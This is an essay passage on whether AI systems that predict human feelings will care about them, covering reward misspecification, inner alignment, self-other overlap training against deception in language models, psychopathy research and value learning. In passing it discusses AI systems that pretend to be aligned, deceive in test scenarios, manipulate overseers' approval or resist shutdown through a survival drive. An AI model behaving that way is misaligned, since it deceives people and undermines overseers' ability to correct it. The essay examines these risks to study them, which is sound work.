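| Quiet hymn | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Comic song | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Poster of grinning faces | 0 | 40 | 0 |

With the crude camera, the software puts up the poster because the camera counts printed smiles as real ones. This is a *wrong concept*, and better recognition fixes it. With the perfect camera, the software plays the comic song because it has a *wrong goal*, which remains however well it recognizes smiles. Even if it could also predict the mourners' comfort perfectly, it would still play the song, because predicted comfort has no effect on its reward.

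The engineers would have to make comfort the goal to get the hymn, which is roughly what Hibbard wanted to do with happiness. So the objection that a machine can predict feelings without caring about them doesn't answer him, since he proposed to connect the prediction to the reward. The worry about wrong concepts and Goodhart's law are stronger objections to his design.

Rewarding a system for comforting people doesn't guarantee that comforting people becomes its goal. It might learn to comfort mourners only because comforted mourners leave good reviews. It would then behave like a system that had the intended goal until comforting mourners stopped earning good reviews. Researchers call the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal *inner alignment*.

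### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave the general argument this slogan in 2013. He was answering the suggestion that we tell a machine to do what people mean, since a machine clever enough to be dangerous should be clever enough to understand what they mean.

Bensinger answers that programmers have to give the machine its goals while it is still too simple to understand an instruction like that one, and that they don't fully understand their own values. Later the machine may understand those values better than they do. It may even know that they would have programmed it differently if they had foreseen the result. But this knowledge gives it a reason to change only if it already has the goal of following their intentions. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to the way people don't give up contraception when they learn that natural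 selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in 2008 that a very intelligent machine would work with deep abstractions and wouldn't confuse smiles with happiness. Yudkowsky replied that many deep abstractions fit any example. An apple, for instance, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something to sell. He added that if the machine were rewarded for smiles, knowing that smiles differ from happiness would only help it concentrate on smiles. His reply addresses the problem of a machine having the wrong goal, but Legg's point still helps with the problem of it having the wrong concept. If a machine already has a good concept of happiness, engineers can try to make that its goal instead of having to build the concept themselves.

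The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues against this view in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He considers a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. He thinks we would call a person who proposed this insane, so it is strange to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He would add "checking code" that stops the machine and consults its programmers whenever its plans seem to depart from what they intended.

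Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them *before* rewiring their brains. He thinks Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that the machine puts efficiency above everything else, and that engineers could rank efficiency lower.

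This is a good reply to the brain-rewiring story. It is weaker against Bensinger, because designers whose machine puts consulting people above efficiency have already succeeded in giving it the right priorities. Loosemore thinks this is easy and MIRI thinks it is very hard, but they agree that it has to be done.

Loosemore also objects that the doomsday stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The machine has information showing that its concepts are vague and its reasoning can go wrong, yet it treats its conclusion about what to do as beyond question. He thinks this comes from imagining AI as a logic engine. Nobody has built a general intelligence that way, and human intelligence seems to work by balancing huge numbers of weak constraints. Today's neural networks are closer to that than to a logic engine. But uncertainty would help only if it extended to the machine's goal.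 The smile-counting software could have very low confidence in its reasoning and still have high confidence that its reward comes from smiles. Russell's machine is safer because it is uncertain about the goal itself.

### What language models changed

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what people meant. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He claims that people can consult GPT-4 as a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. This goes beyond understanding human values, because a machine that merely understood them might lie about them or stay silent, while GPT-4 tells people which outcomes are good and bad when they ask. Barnett grants that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values,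 and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

Barnett argues that MIRI used to describe building such a function as a hard problem in its own right. He quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

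Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people approve of. The complexity of human values matters, in his view, because engineers have to get all of it into the machine's *preferences*, which he considers much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but they were never the main obstacle. In 2024 he added a similar note to an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a wish-granting device gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building.

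Yudkowsky's older writing supports Barnett more than this reply suggests. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as "one of communication", meaning that training data can't fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". The worry there is that a machine will learn the wrong concept, and language models have learned those boundaries much better than the essay would lead a reader to expect, at least for familiar cases. But the essay also ends by describing a machine that has the right concept and the wrong goal, so Yudkowsky was already distinguishing the two problems when he wrote it.

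Both sides made concessions. Yudkowsky said that he hadn't expected GPT-4, and that language models were a small reason for optimism because human-readable sentences might become central to how an AI thinks. He thought the success of deep learning in general was a much larger reason for pessimism, because its workings are so opaque. Bensinger had already admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such good language ability so early, and in the same discussion he said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. A year later Barnett said that his wording had been careless, and he restated his point in terms of behaviour. He said that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend, whereas many earlier writers expected AI to pursue a badly stated goal literally.

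Even with these concessions, it is unclear how useful it would be to have a function the system can consult about what is good. Bensinger pointed out that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Another commenter replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning and judge every plan as the system forms it. That seems right, and it is an advantage, but the system would still have to act on the model's judgments.

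### Why values might be harder to instil than beliefs

Bensinger's main reason is that reality "bites back" against a machine's false beliefs but not against its bad preferences. A machine that reasons badly about human psychology will probably make mistakes about economics too, and training on either subject will help correct its mistakes in both. This training doesn't correct cruelty, because a cruel machine can predict the economy as well as a kind one.

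One commenter objected that in training, the feedback comes from the engineers, who can penalise cruelty as reliably as they penalise false predictions and can make the feedback finer as the machine improves. Bensinger replied with the example of a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do that, because its programmers want diamonds, it will produce as many as a machine that really wants diamonds, so training would reward both equally.

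Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, made the point more precise. As a machine's model of the world improves, it takes less information to specify anything in that model, including human values and every rival goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training halves a goal's chances for every extra bit needed to specify it. If human values take 1,000 bits and a rival goal takes 990, the odds favour the rival by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A better model of the world might cut these figures to 20 and 10 bits. Human values would then be far easier to specify, but the odds against them would still be about 1,000 to 1.

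The argument depends on the gap staying roughly constant, and nobody knows whether it does. Hubinger thought the success of language models was some evidence that the goal of just predicting text is relatively easy to pick out. He was unsure whether it is easier to pick out than the goal of a machine that only pretends to be aligned.

The best reason to think that predicting feelings could help a machine care about them comes from how language models are trained. Bensinger assumed in 2013 that programmers would have to set a machine's goals before it understood what they meant. Language models reverse that order, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to be helpful. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) that learning concepts like honesty and helpfulness this early makes them more likely to shape a model's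 motivations, though he agrees that a model can understand them without being motivated by them. A model that already has a good concept of grief may need only a little training to start comforting people, but that training could also teach it to exploit them.

### What would count as evidence

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky why he thought GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't hold them, and what someone would expect to see if that claim were false. This is a fair question because a system could behave well in training whether it held human preferences or only predicted them, as Yudkowsky's mannequin-maker does until it is strong enough to stop.

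One way to test this view would be to improve a model's predictions of feelings without rewarding kindness, then see whether it treated people better when exploiting them would serve its goal. If it reliably did, that would be evidence against the view as a claim about how machines actually turn out, even if knowing and caring could still be separate in principle. A less informative test would be to take two copies of a model that predicts feelings well, and train one to comfort people and the other to sell them things they don't need. If both still predicted feelings equally well, this would confirm that the same knowledge can serve opposite goals, but the existence of con men already makes that result likely.

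Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's outlook, accepts that current language models care about people's preferences, but he doubts that they care *robustly*. A model might also care about other things, such as accurate prediction, or it might pursue people's approval instead of what is good for them. Its concern might also not last once it runs for a long time with much more power. Kovarik says he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, without extra filters on their inputs and outputs.

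Researchers could also alter a model's internal estimate of how distressed the widow is and see whether its choices change. A change would show only that the model uses the estimate, which a con man would also do. They would also need to check, across many situations, whether a higher estimate leads the model to help her even when helping earns it nothing.

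## The view that a machine must share human feelings

A con man can read a widow's feelings correctly and cheat her anyway. One explanation is that her grief doesn't affect him, and some researchers think a machine without feelings would be like him. They tend to conflate two claims. The *knowledge claim* is that nobody can fully know what others value without having felt something similar. The *motivation claim* is that someone without feelings could fully know what others value and still not be moved by it.

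Either claim could be true without the other. If only the knowledge claim is true, a machine without feelings will misjudge some funerals even if it wants to help. If only the motivation claim is true instead, the machine could predict exactly how each song would affect the widow but would have no reason to care which one she heard.

### Hume and Smith on sympathy

Both claims have roots in the work of David Hume and Adam Smith, the best-known defenders of *moral sentimentalism*, the view that moral judgements rest on feelings and not on reason alone. Hume argued for something like the motivation claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that moral judgements move people to act and that reason alone never does. People can use reason only to learn what is true and which actions lead to which results, so they must also want one of those results before they act.

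A machine might meet this argument's requirement without feeling anything. Hume counted "calm passions" among the things that move people, and he thought people know these passions more by their effects than by any sensation. A goal that steers a machine's behaviour might play the same role.

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) is closer to the knowledge claim. Smith wrote that we never experience other people's feelings directly, so even when our own brother is on the rack, we can only imagine what we would feel in his place. He also saw that imagining ourselves in someone else's place can mislead us. We pity the dead, who feel nothing, because we imagine lying in the grave ourselves.

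### Two ways to understand a mourner

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued over how people work out what others think and feel. Simulation theorists, such as Alvin Goldman, side with Smith. They think a friend predicts how the widow will react to a song by imagining being widowed, noticing her own reaction and attributing it to the widow, after allowing for differences between them. Theory theorists, such as Alison Gopnik, think people apply generalisations they have learned, for instance that a couple's wedding song is hard to hear at a funeral.

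A machine with no feelings can't simulate a person's feelings as a friend can, but it can learn generalisations about them from what people write. So the claim that a machine must share human feelings to know them depends on how much of that knowledge can come only from simulation.

In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that people born unable to feel pain recognised pain in faces about as well as anyone else, but underestimated the pain of injuries when there was no face or cry to go by. Having felt pain seems to help most when there is little other evidence. Machines without feelings may have a similar weakness. The video models described earlier predicted many feelings from rated examples, but such models should have the most trouble with situations that nobody has rated or described, where a friend could still ask herself how she would feel.

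Shared emotions might also make values quicker to learn. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that human values may rest on emotional systems that all mammals share (play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care), with human social life and culture added on top. A machine that started from this structure might need fewer examples to learn what people value, and might do less harm while learning. That would make something like human emotions, or even just a good description of them, useful to a machine but not necessary.

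### What psychopaths know

Researchers can test both claims by studying people with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little empathy or remorse, and often crime. If psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, that favours the knowledge claim, but if they can and behave badly anyway, that favours the motivation claim.

The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task from research on children. Even young children think that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine. Blair gave stories about both kinds of rule-breaking to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that the psychopathic patients struggled to tell the moral rules from the conventional ones, which Blair attributed to their lack of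 empathy.

Oddly, though, the patients' mistake was to treat breaches of convention as wrong even with permission, rather than to excuse hitting. Those who hoped for release had a reason to condemn everything, so they may have understood the difference between hitting and breaking a convention but hidden that they did.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so the offenders could not just condemn them all. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders identified the wrongs. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

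The two tasks differ in much the same way as R² and r. A constant error lowers R² but does not affect r. Similarly, a patient who judged every act too harshly would fail Blair's test but could pass the later one if he ranked the acts correctly.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this made the later test too easy. Someone who knows that half the acts belong in each group can sort them by picking up patterns in how other people talk about right and wrong. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, but that offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Feelings may therefore help when intelligence isn't enough. But if someone can do this well by using patterns in how people talk, a language model is unusually well placed to use them too.

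### What psychopaths choose

Some studies measure what people judge to be right separately from what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas and said both whether an action was acceptable and whether they would take it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, more often said they would take the "utilitarian" action, such as harming one person to save several, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable.

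This fits the "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour that researchers have seen in psychopaths, according to Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012). However, the students were not psychopaths, and they reported what they would do in imaginary cases.

Other results are less clear. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study in which some participants said what they found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The answers suggested that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. In a sample of criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, though separate components of psychopathy were related to those decisions in opposite directions.

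The evidence for the knowledge claim is strongest for fear. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to expect a frightening remark to frighten them (r = −0.38, or about 14% of the variation). This helped explain statistically why they found such remarks more acceptable, although the evidence for this link was weak (p = 0.044). Smith would have expected these results, since someone who doesn't expect to be afraid has little fear to imagine in others.

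### From psychopaths to machines

Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article about research at the University of Southern California, applies all this to AI. A human sociopath learns to respond to other people's emotions in a purely intellectual way, and may still harm them. On this account AI does the same, and it lacks even the sociopath's fear of being hurt or punished. (Whether language models feel nothing at all is less certain than the article assumes, given that they may have functional emotions.)

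The human evidence supports part of this argument, since it suggests that people can know what others feel, and what is right, without behaving well. It can't show that only feelings would make them behave well, because everyone studied had a human brain and human wants. The con man lacks pity, but he also wants the widow's money, and without that greed his lack of pity would do her little harm. A machine without feelings has no greed either, unless its designers give it something similar, such as by rewarding the funeral home's software for sales.

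The link between psychopathy and bad behaviour is also partly a matter of definition, because the standard checklist includes a criminal record among the signs of psychopathy.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Since the early 1990s, engineers have been building robots and animated characters that respond to people's emotions. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, call this *computational empathy*, in which a system simulates empathy by recognising and responding to emotional states. Virtual counsellors and tutors use it.

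In 2023 the neuroscientists Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and others argued in the journal *Science Robotics* that this kind of work neglects feeling and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. They wanted machines with full empathy and artificial vulnerability. Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

The idea of vulnerable machines comes from a 2019 paper by Kingson Man and Damasio. Living things have to keep conditions such as temperature and energy within a safe range, a process biologists call *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio proposed machines that do the same for a body of their own, possibly a virtual one. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises their hope that such machines would behave intelligently and might also respond with empathy.

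In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a version of this in simulations. In the simplest one, two agents each have either high or low energy, and one of them, the Possessor, has food. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. If it has high energy and passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low.

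The Possessor learns to reduce its "drive", which is roughly its distress. This is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- With no empathy, it knows only its own energy and has only its own drive.
- With cognitive empathy, it can also see its partner's energy.
- With affective empathy, it can't see its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counts towards its own.
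- With full empathy, it has both.

Only the two versions that shared the partner's drive kept both agents going for long. The version with full empathy was also better at passing food when the partner needed it.

Looking one step ahead shows why. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food carries a 10% risk of adding 2.94 to the Possessor's own drive, an expected increase of 0.29. A Possessor with only cognitive empathy gets nothing in return, so it eats. With full empathy, passing also relieves it of half of its partner's 2.94, a gain of 1.47, so it passes the food.

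This clearly shows that an agent needs a goal to act on what it knows. But the result follows from arithmetic that can be done before any training begins, and that arithmetic doesn't involve feeling. Yoshida and Man's "affective empathy" is an extra term in the agent's objective. Hibbard's proposal to reward a machine for people's happiness was much the same.

The arithmetic doesn't require a vulnerable body, either. A Possessor that needed no energy and had only its partner's distress to reduce would pass the food every time. A vulnerable Possessor feeds itself first when both are low on energy, because it gains 2.94 from eating and only 1.47 from feeding its partner.

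Having its own body does help the Possessor understand its partner. In another experiment, the Possessor could see only the partner's "expression", a set of five numbers that depends on the partner's energy. It learned to read expressions by watching how its own changed with its energy, much as simulation theorists think people do. In a small grid world, pairs with full empathy lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps if the Possessor had learned this, and about 1,100 to 1,200 if it hadn't. With cognitive empathy alone, they lasted no more than about 370 steps either way. But the programmers had given both agents the same link between energy and expression, and a robot with a low battery has no such link in common with a hungry person, let alone a grieving one.

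Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that care can grow out of vulnerability. An agent that can break down or die has a reason to keep its options open. They argue that, over a long enough period, it will have more options if the agents around it also do well, and that it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. They mention a simulated agent that had no explicit goal of helping but gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. This happened when the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states.

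Care of this kind seems to depend on needing others. A robot on a space mission may need its crew, but a machine far more capable than people might not need them, and the widow has little to offer it. Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves cite the finding that agents helped only when a partner's distress affected their own drive, which suggests that vulnerability alone wasn't enough.

They also concede that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down or corrected, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. However, Russell's hotel-booking robot lets Harriet switch it off because its only aim is to benefit her. A survival drive would give it a reason of its own to refuse.

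### Sympathy and spite

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looks for the source of care in the brain's reward system. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he proposed that researchers reverse-engineer the innate reactions that contribute to people's social behaviour and moral intuitions. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he sketched a hypothesis about how these reactions work, and in *Social drives 1* (2025) he described some of its consequences.

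Byrnes suggests that compassion and spite come from the same circuit deep in the brain. When the brain treats someone as a friend, their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad. When it treats them as an enemy, the reverse is true. The change needed to produce this reversal could be small. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the Possessor would gain from keeping its partner hungry if the partner's drive counted for −0.5 instead of 0.5. A machine that shared human feelings could therefore end up with envy and spite as well as pity. Sarma and colleagues' list of mammalian emotions includes rage as well as care.

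Even sympathy for friends has bad effects. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, and looking away relieves the discomfort as well as helping does. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. Sympathy also makes it easy for others to manipulate people by acting distressed. And it gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, the kind of shortcut that Hibbard came to fear from his own machine. Byrnes thinks people mostly resist this because they also want others to approve of them. If so, a machine with only sympathy would lack one of the things that restrain sympathetic people.

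The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader case in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what someone else feels, and he compares it to a spotlight because it picks out people who are close or similar to us. It is also insensitive to numbers, so one identified child can count for more than thousands of anonymous ones. He prefers compassion guided by reason, where compassion means caring about people without sharing their feelings. His view is compatible with a weak motivation claim, since compassion is still a motive, but not with the idea that the motive must come from sharing what others feel. *Social drives 1* accepts part of this argument, noting that a person with too much sympathy for one friend may harm someone else, or may comfort the friend now and leave him worse off later.

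Smith knew about the bias too. He wrote that a man wouldn't sleep tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would snore through the ruin of a hundred million people in China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing them to save his finger. Smith attributed this horror to reason and conscience, because he thought the man's sympathy was far too weak to explain it.

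A machine might escape some of these biases. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) describes informal tests in which ChatGPT, unlike people, did not withhold empathy from strangers or show fatigue in expressing it. But the tests covered only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether it would act on a stranger's behalf.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) borrow one feature of human empathy without the body or the drives. Parts of the brain respond similarly to a person's own pain and to someone else's. Studies the team cites found more of this overlap in people who had performed extreme acts of altruism, and less in people with psychopathic traits. The team tried to increase a similar overlap in language models, hoping to make them more honest.

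The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the model's activity at one internal layer for each prompt, then adjusted the model to shrink the average squared difference between the two recordings.

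In the main test, the model plays a character who wants to steal an expensive object. A burglar called Bob asks which room the object is in, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The team also tried two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the untrained models deceived almost every time. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

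| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, told to be honest | Burglar, after training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

These are large effects for a method that takes little computing time. Training all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one chip. The two larger models lost a little general ability, and all three could still nearly always distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple. Comparing the method with a request for honesty also doesn't show whether ordinary training on honest answers would have worked as well.

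It is also unclear whether overlap explains the results. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the team's usual measure of overlap did not change. The team found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers.

The team also trained an agent in a simple game that rewarded it for luring another agent into a trap. With overlap training, it behaved much more like an honest agent, although the game still rewarded deception. But the team continued the overlap training throughout. Byrnes argues that because a brain never stops learning, a desire that no longer predicts reward soon disappears. An artificial agent might likewise go back to luring others into traps once the overlap training stopped.

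A model with more overlap doesn't necessarily care about Bob, either. If it answers him as it would answer itself, it names the room with the expensive object because it wants that room. This answer happens to be honest, and it suits Bob because he wants the same thing. Treating people like oneself can go wrong when they want something different. *Social drives 1* describes the human version of this mistake, in which sympathy leads us to want others to have what we would enjoy ourselves. For example, a kind friend who couldn't bear to hear the football song at her own husband's funeral might leave it off the widow's playlist.

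## The view that feelings are a poor guide to values

An undertaker who knew how every song would make the widow feel, and cared only about that, would leave out the football song. He would mean well but get it wrong, because she would rather keep her promise than avoid the pain. Some critics think a machine that learned values from feelings would make the same mistake, even if it predicted feelings perfectly and cared about people.

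### The experience machine

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He asked whether we would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

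*Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes two more machines that Nozick imagined. One turns people into the sort of person they want to be, and the other also brings about the results they want in the world. Nozick thought we would still refuse to use them, because we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

Suppose the widow is too ill to attend the funeral. The undertaker could play the hymn, which the other mourners prefer, and tell her that he played the football song. If she never finds out, she will feel the same as if he had played it. A program that scores outcomes by her future feelings must therefore give both outcomes the same score, however accurate its predictions are. But if someone described the plan to her beforehand, she would surely object.

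People's refusal to enter the machine may not support Nozick's conclusion. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains the refusal. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, makes a similar case and adds that people may dislike risk.

De Brigard had tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, then asked whether they would like to unplug. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he did not describe real life, 46% stayed. When real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed, which is hard to explain unless people are attached to the lives they know.

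Weijers later asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. Just over half favoured the machine, 40 percentage points more than with Nozick's story. Status quo bias and similar distortions therefore seem to explain many refusals, but a large minority still chose reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) disputes that such results rescue hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself.

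A machine can learn what people value without settling whether hedonism is true. If many people care about more than their experiences, the machine has to learn that, even if some philosophers think those people are mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses how moral concerns could distort people's answers. For example, a father might refuse to plug in because his children need him. Philosophers want to set such reasons aside when asking what makes a life good for the person living it, but a machine learning what the father values needs to know his reason.

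### Sadness, guilt and grief

People usually avoid sadness, yet they seek out sad music. This may be a case of people valuing something that makes them feel bad, depending on why they listen.

Listeners may hear sadness in sad music without feeling it, or they may feel sad and enjoy it. In 2017 Jonna Vuoskoski and Tuomas Eerola found that feeling moved explained the link between how sad a piece made listeners feel and how much they liked it. In 2024 Schubert asked 50 people to choose a sad piece they loved and imagine that it no longer made them sad, and 82% said they would enjoy it less. Under either explanation, a program that predicts enjoyment could still recommend the right song, but one that predicts only sadness could not.

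Sad music is a problem for predicted enjoyment only when people choose music they don't expect to enjoy. The grief-stricken sorrow reported in Eerola and Peltola's survey was painful, but some mourners may want it anyway, to remember someone. Most of the time, people like how sad music makes them feel, so it is weaker evidence against feelings as a guide to values than it seems.

Guilt is a better example. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. The driver might refuse a pill that removed the feeling. Someone who has broken a promise has even more reason to refuse, since the guilt may lead him to apologise.

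Maya Tamir and colleagues asked about 2,300 students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Most wanted to feel more pleasant emotions than they did, but about one in ten wanted to feel more anger, hatred or other unpleasant emotions. People whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted tended to be more satisfied with their lives, even when those emotions were unpleasant. The study was correlational, so satisfied people may just want to change less about themselves. Still, it suggests that a system should find out which feelings a person wants before it tries to give her pleasant ones.

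### Mistakes about future feelings

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have spent decades studying how people predict their own feelings. The error they stress most is the *impact bias*, the tendency to expect events to affect us more strongly, or for longer, than they do. In a study they published with colleagues in 2000, college football fans overestimated how long a win or a loss would affect their happiness. Fans who first thought about what else they would be doing in the following days made more moderate predictions. People also tend to underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news.

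Some of this bias may come from how the questions are worded. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people asked how they will feel *in general* often say how they will feel *about the event* instead. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears when the question is clear.

These errors are a reason to distrust what people say they will feel, but not predictions based on what people actually felt. They are one of the better arguments for having a machine predict feelings. The widow may dread the football song for weeks and then find that the pain passes in an afternoon. A program that had learned from thousands of other mourners could predict this. The errors would still affect a program that had learned from imagined feelings, or one that, like Hibbard's later design, relied on people to rate futures they had not lived through.

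Even a correct prediction of a widow's feelings may not tell us what she wants. Many widowed people recover within months, sooner than they would have guessed. The philosopher Dan Moller (2007) thinks we have some reason to regret this, because it suggests that we matter less to the people who love us than we supposed. The widow might therefore be dismayed by an accurate forecast of her recovery.

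### Emotions as perceptions of value

Some philosophers accept all these cases and still think emotions are a good source of evidence. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), Christine Tappolet argues that emotions are a kind of perception. To someone afraid of a dog, the dog seems dangerous in much the same way that it looks brown. Perceptions can be wrong and can persist after we know they are wrong. Two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we measure them, and a nervous flyer stays nervous after reading the accident statistics.

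Critics reply that emotions, unlike perceptions, need reasons. We can ask the flyer why he is afraid, but it would be odd to ask why he sees the seat as blue. If his fear is only as good as his reasons for it, we should look at those reasons instead. This is a serious objection to the claim that emotions reveal what is *really* valuable. It matters less for value learning, because even fear based on bad reasons is evidence that the flyer cares about staying alive.

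On Tappolet's view, the football song is a less damaging example than it first seemed. The widow would feel pain if she heard the song, but she would also feel guilty if she left it out. A score for the song's pleasantness records the pain and misses the guilt. A program that predicted both would have some evidence that she has a reason to play it. The case for feelings is therefore much weaker when engineers reduce them to a single number. (Even joy alone told Mazeika and colleagues very little about which of two videos people would find more pleasant.)

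Tappolet's view also gives a reason not to treat feelings as a score to raise. A system could relieve the widow's guilt by playing the song, or by convincing her that promises to the dead don't count. If her guilt is evidence that the promise matters to her, only playing the song respects the promise. But a system that maximises her comfort would convince her that the promise doesn't count if that spared her more pain.

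### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

If emotions are fallible, a machine needs a way to tell when they are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't learn this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person with two functions. The reward function, R, scores everything she might do in each situation according to what she wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy, π, which is what she does in every situation. The observer's task is to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy, so that p(R) = π.

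Every possible reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever R is. So even an observer who knew what the widow would do in every situation could not rule out any set of values.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, but here simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann give three very simple explanations that fit anyone's behaviour:

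- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The widow who wants R and pursues it fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a widow who wants the reverse and is correspondingly bad at pursuing it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a computer program.

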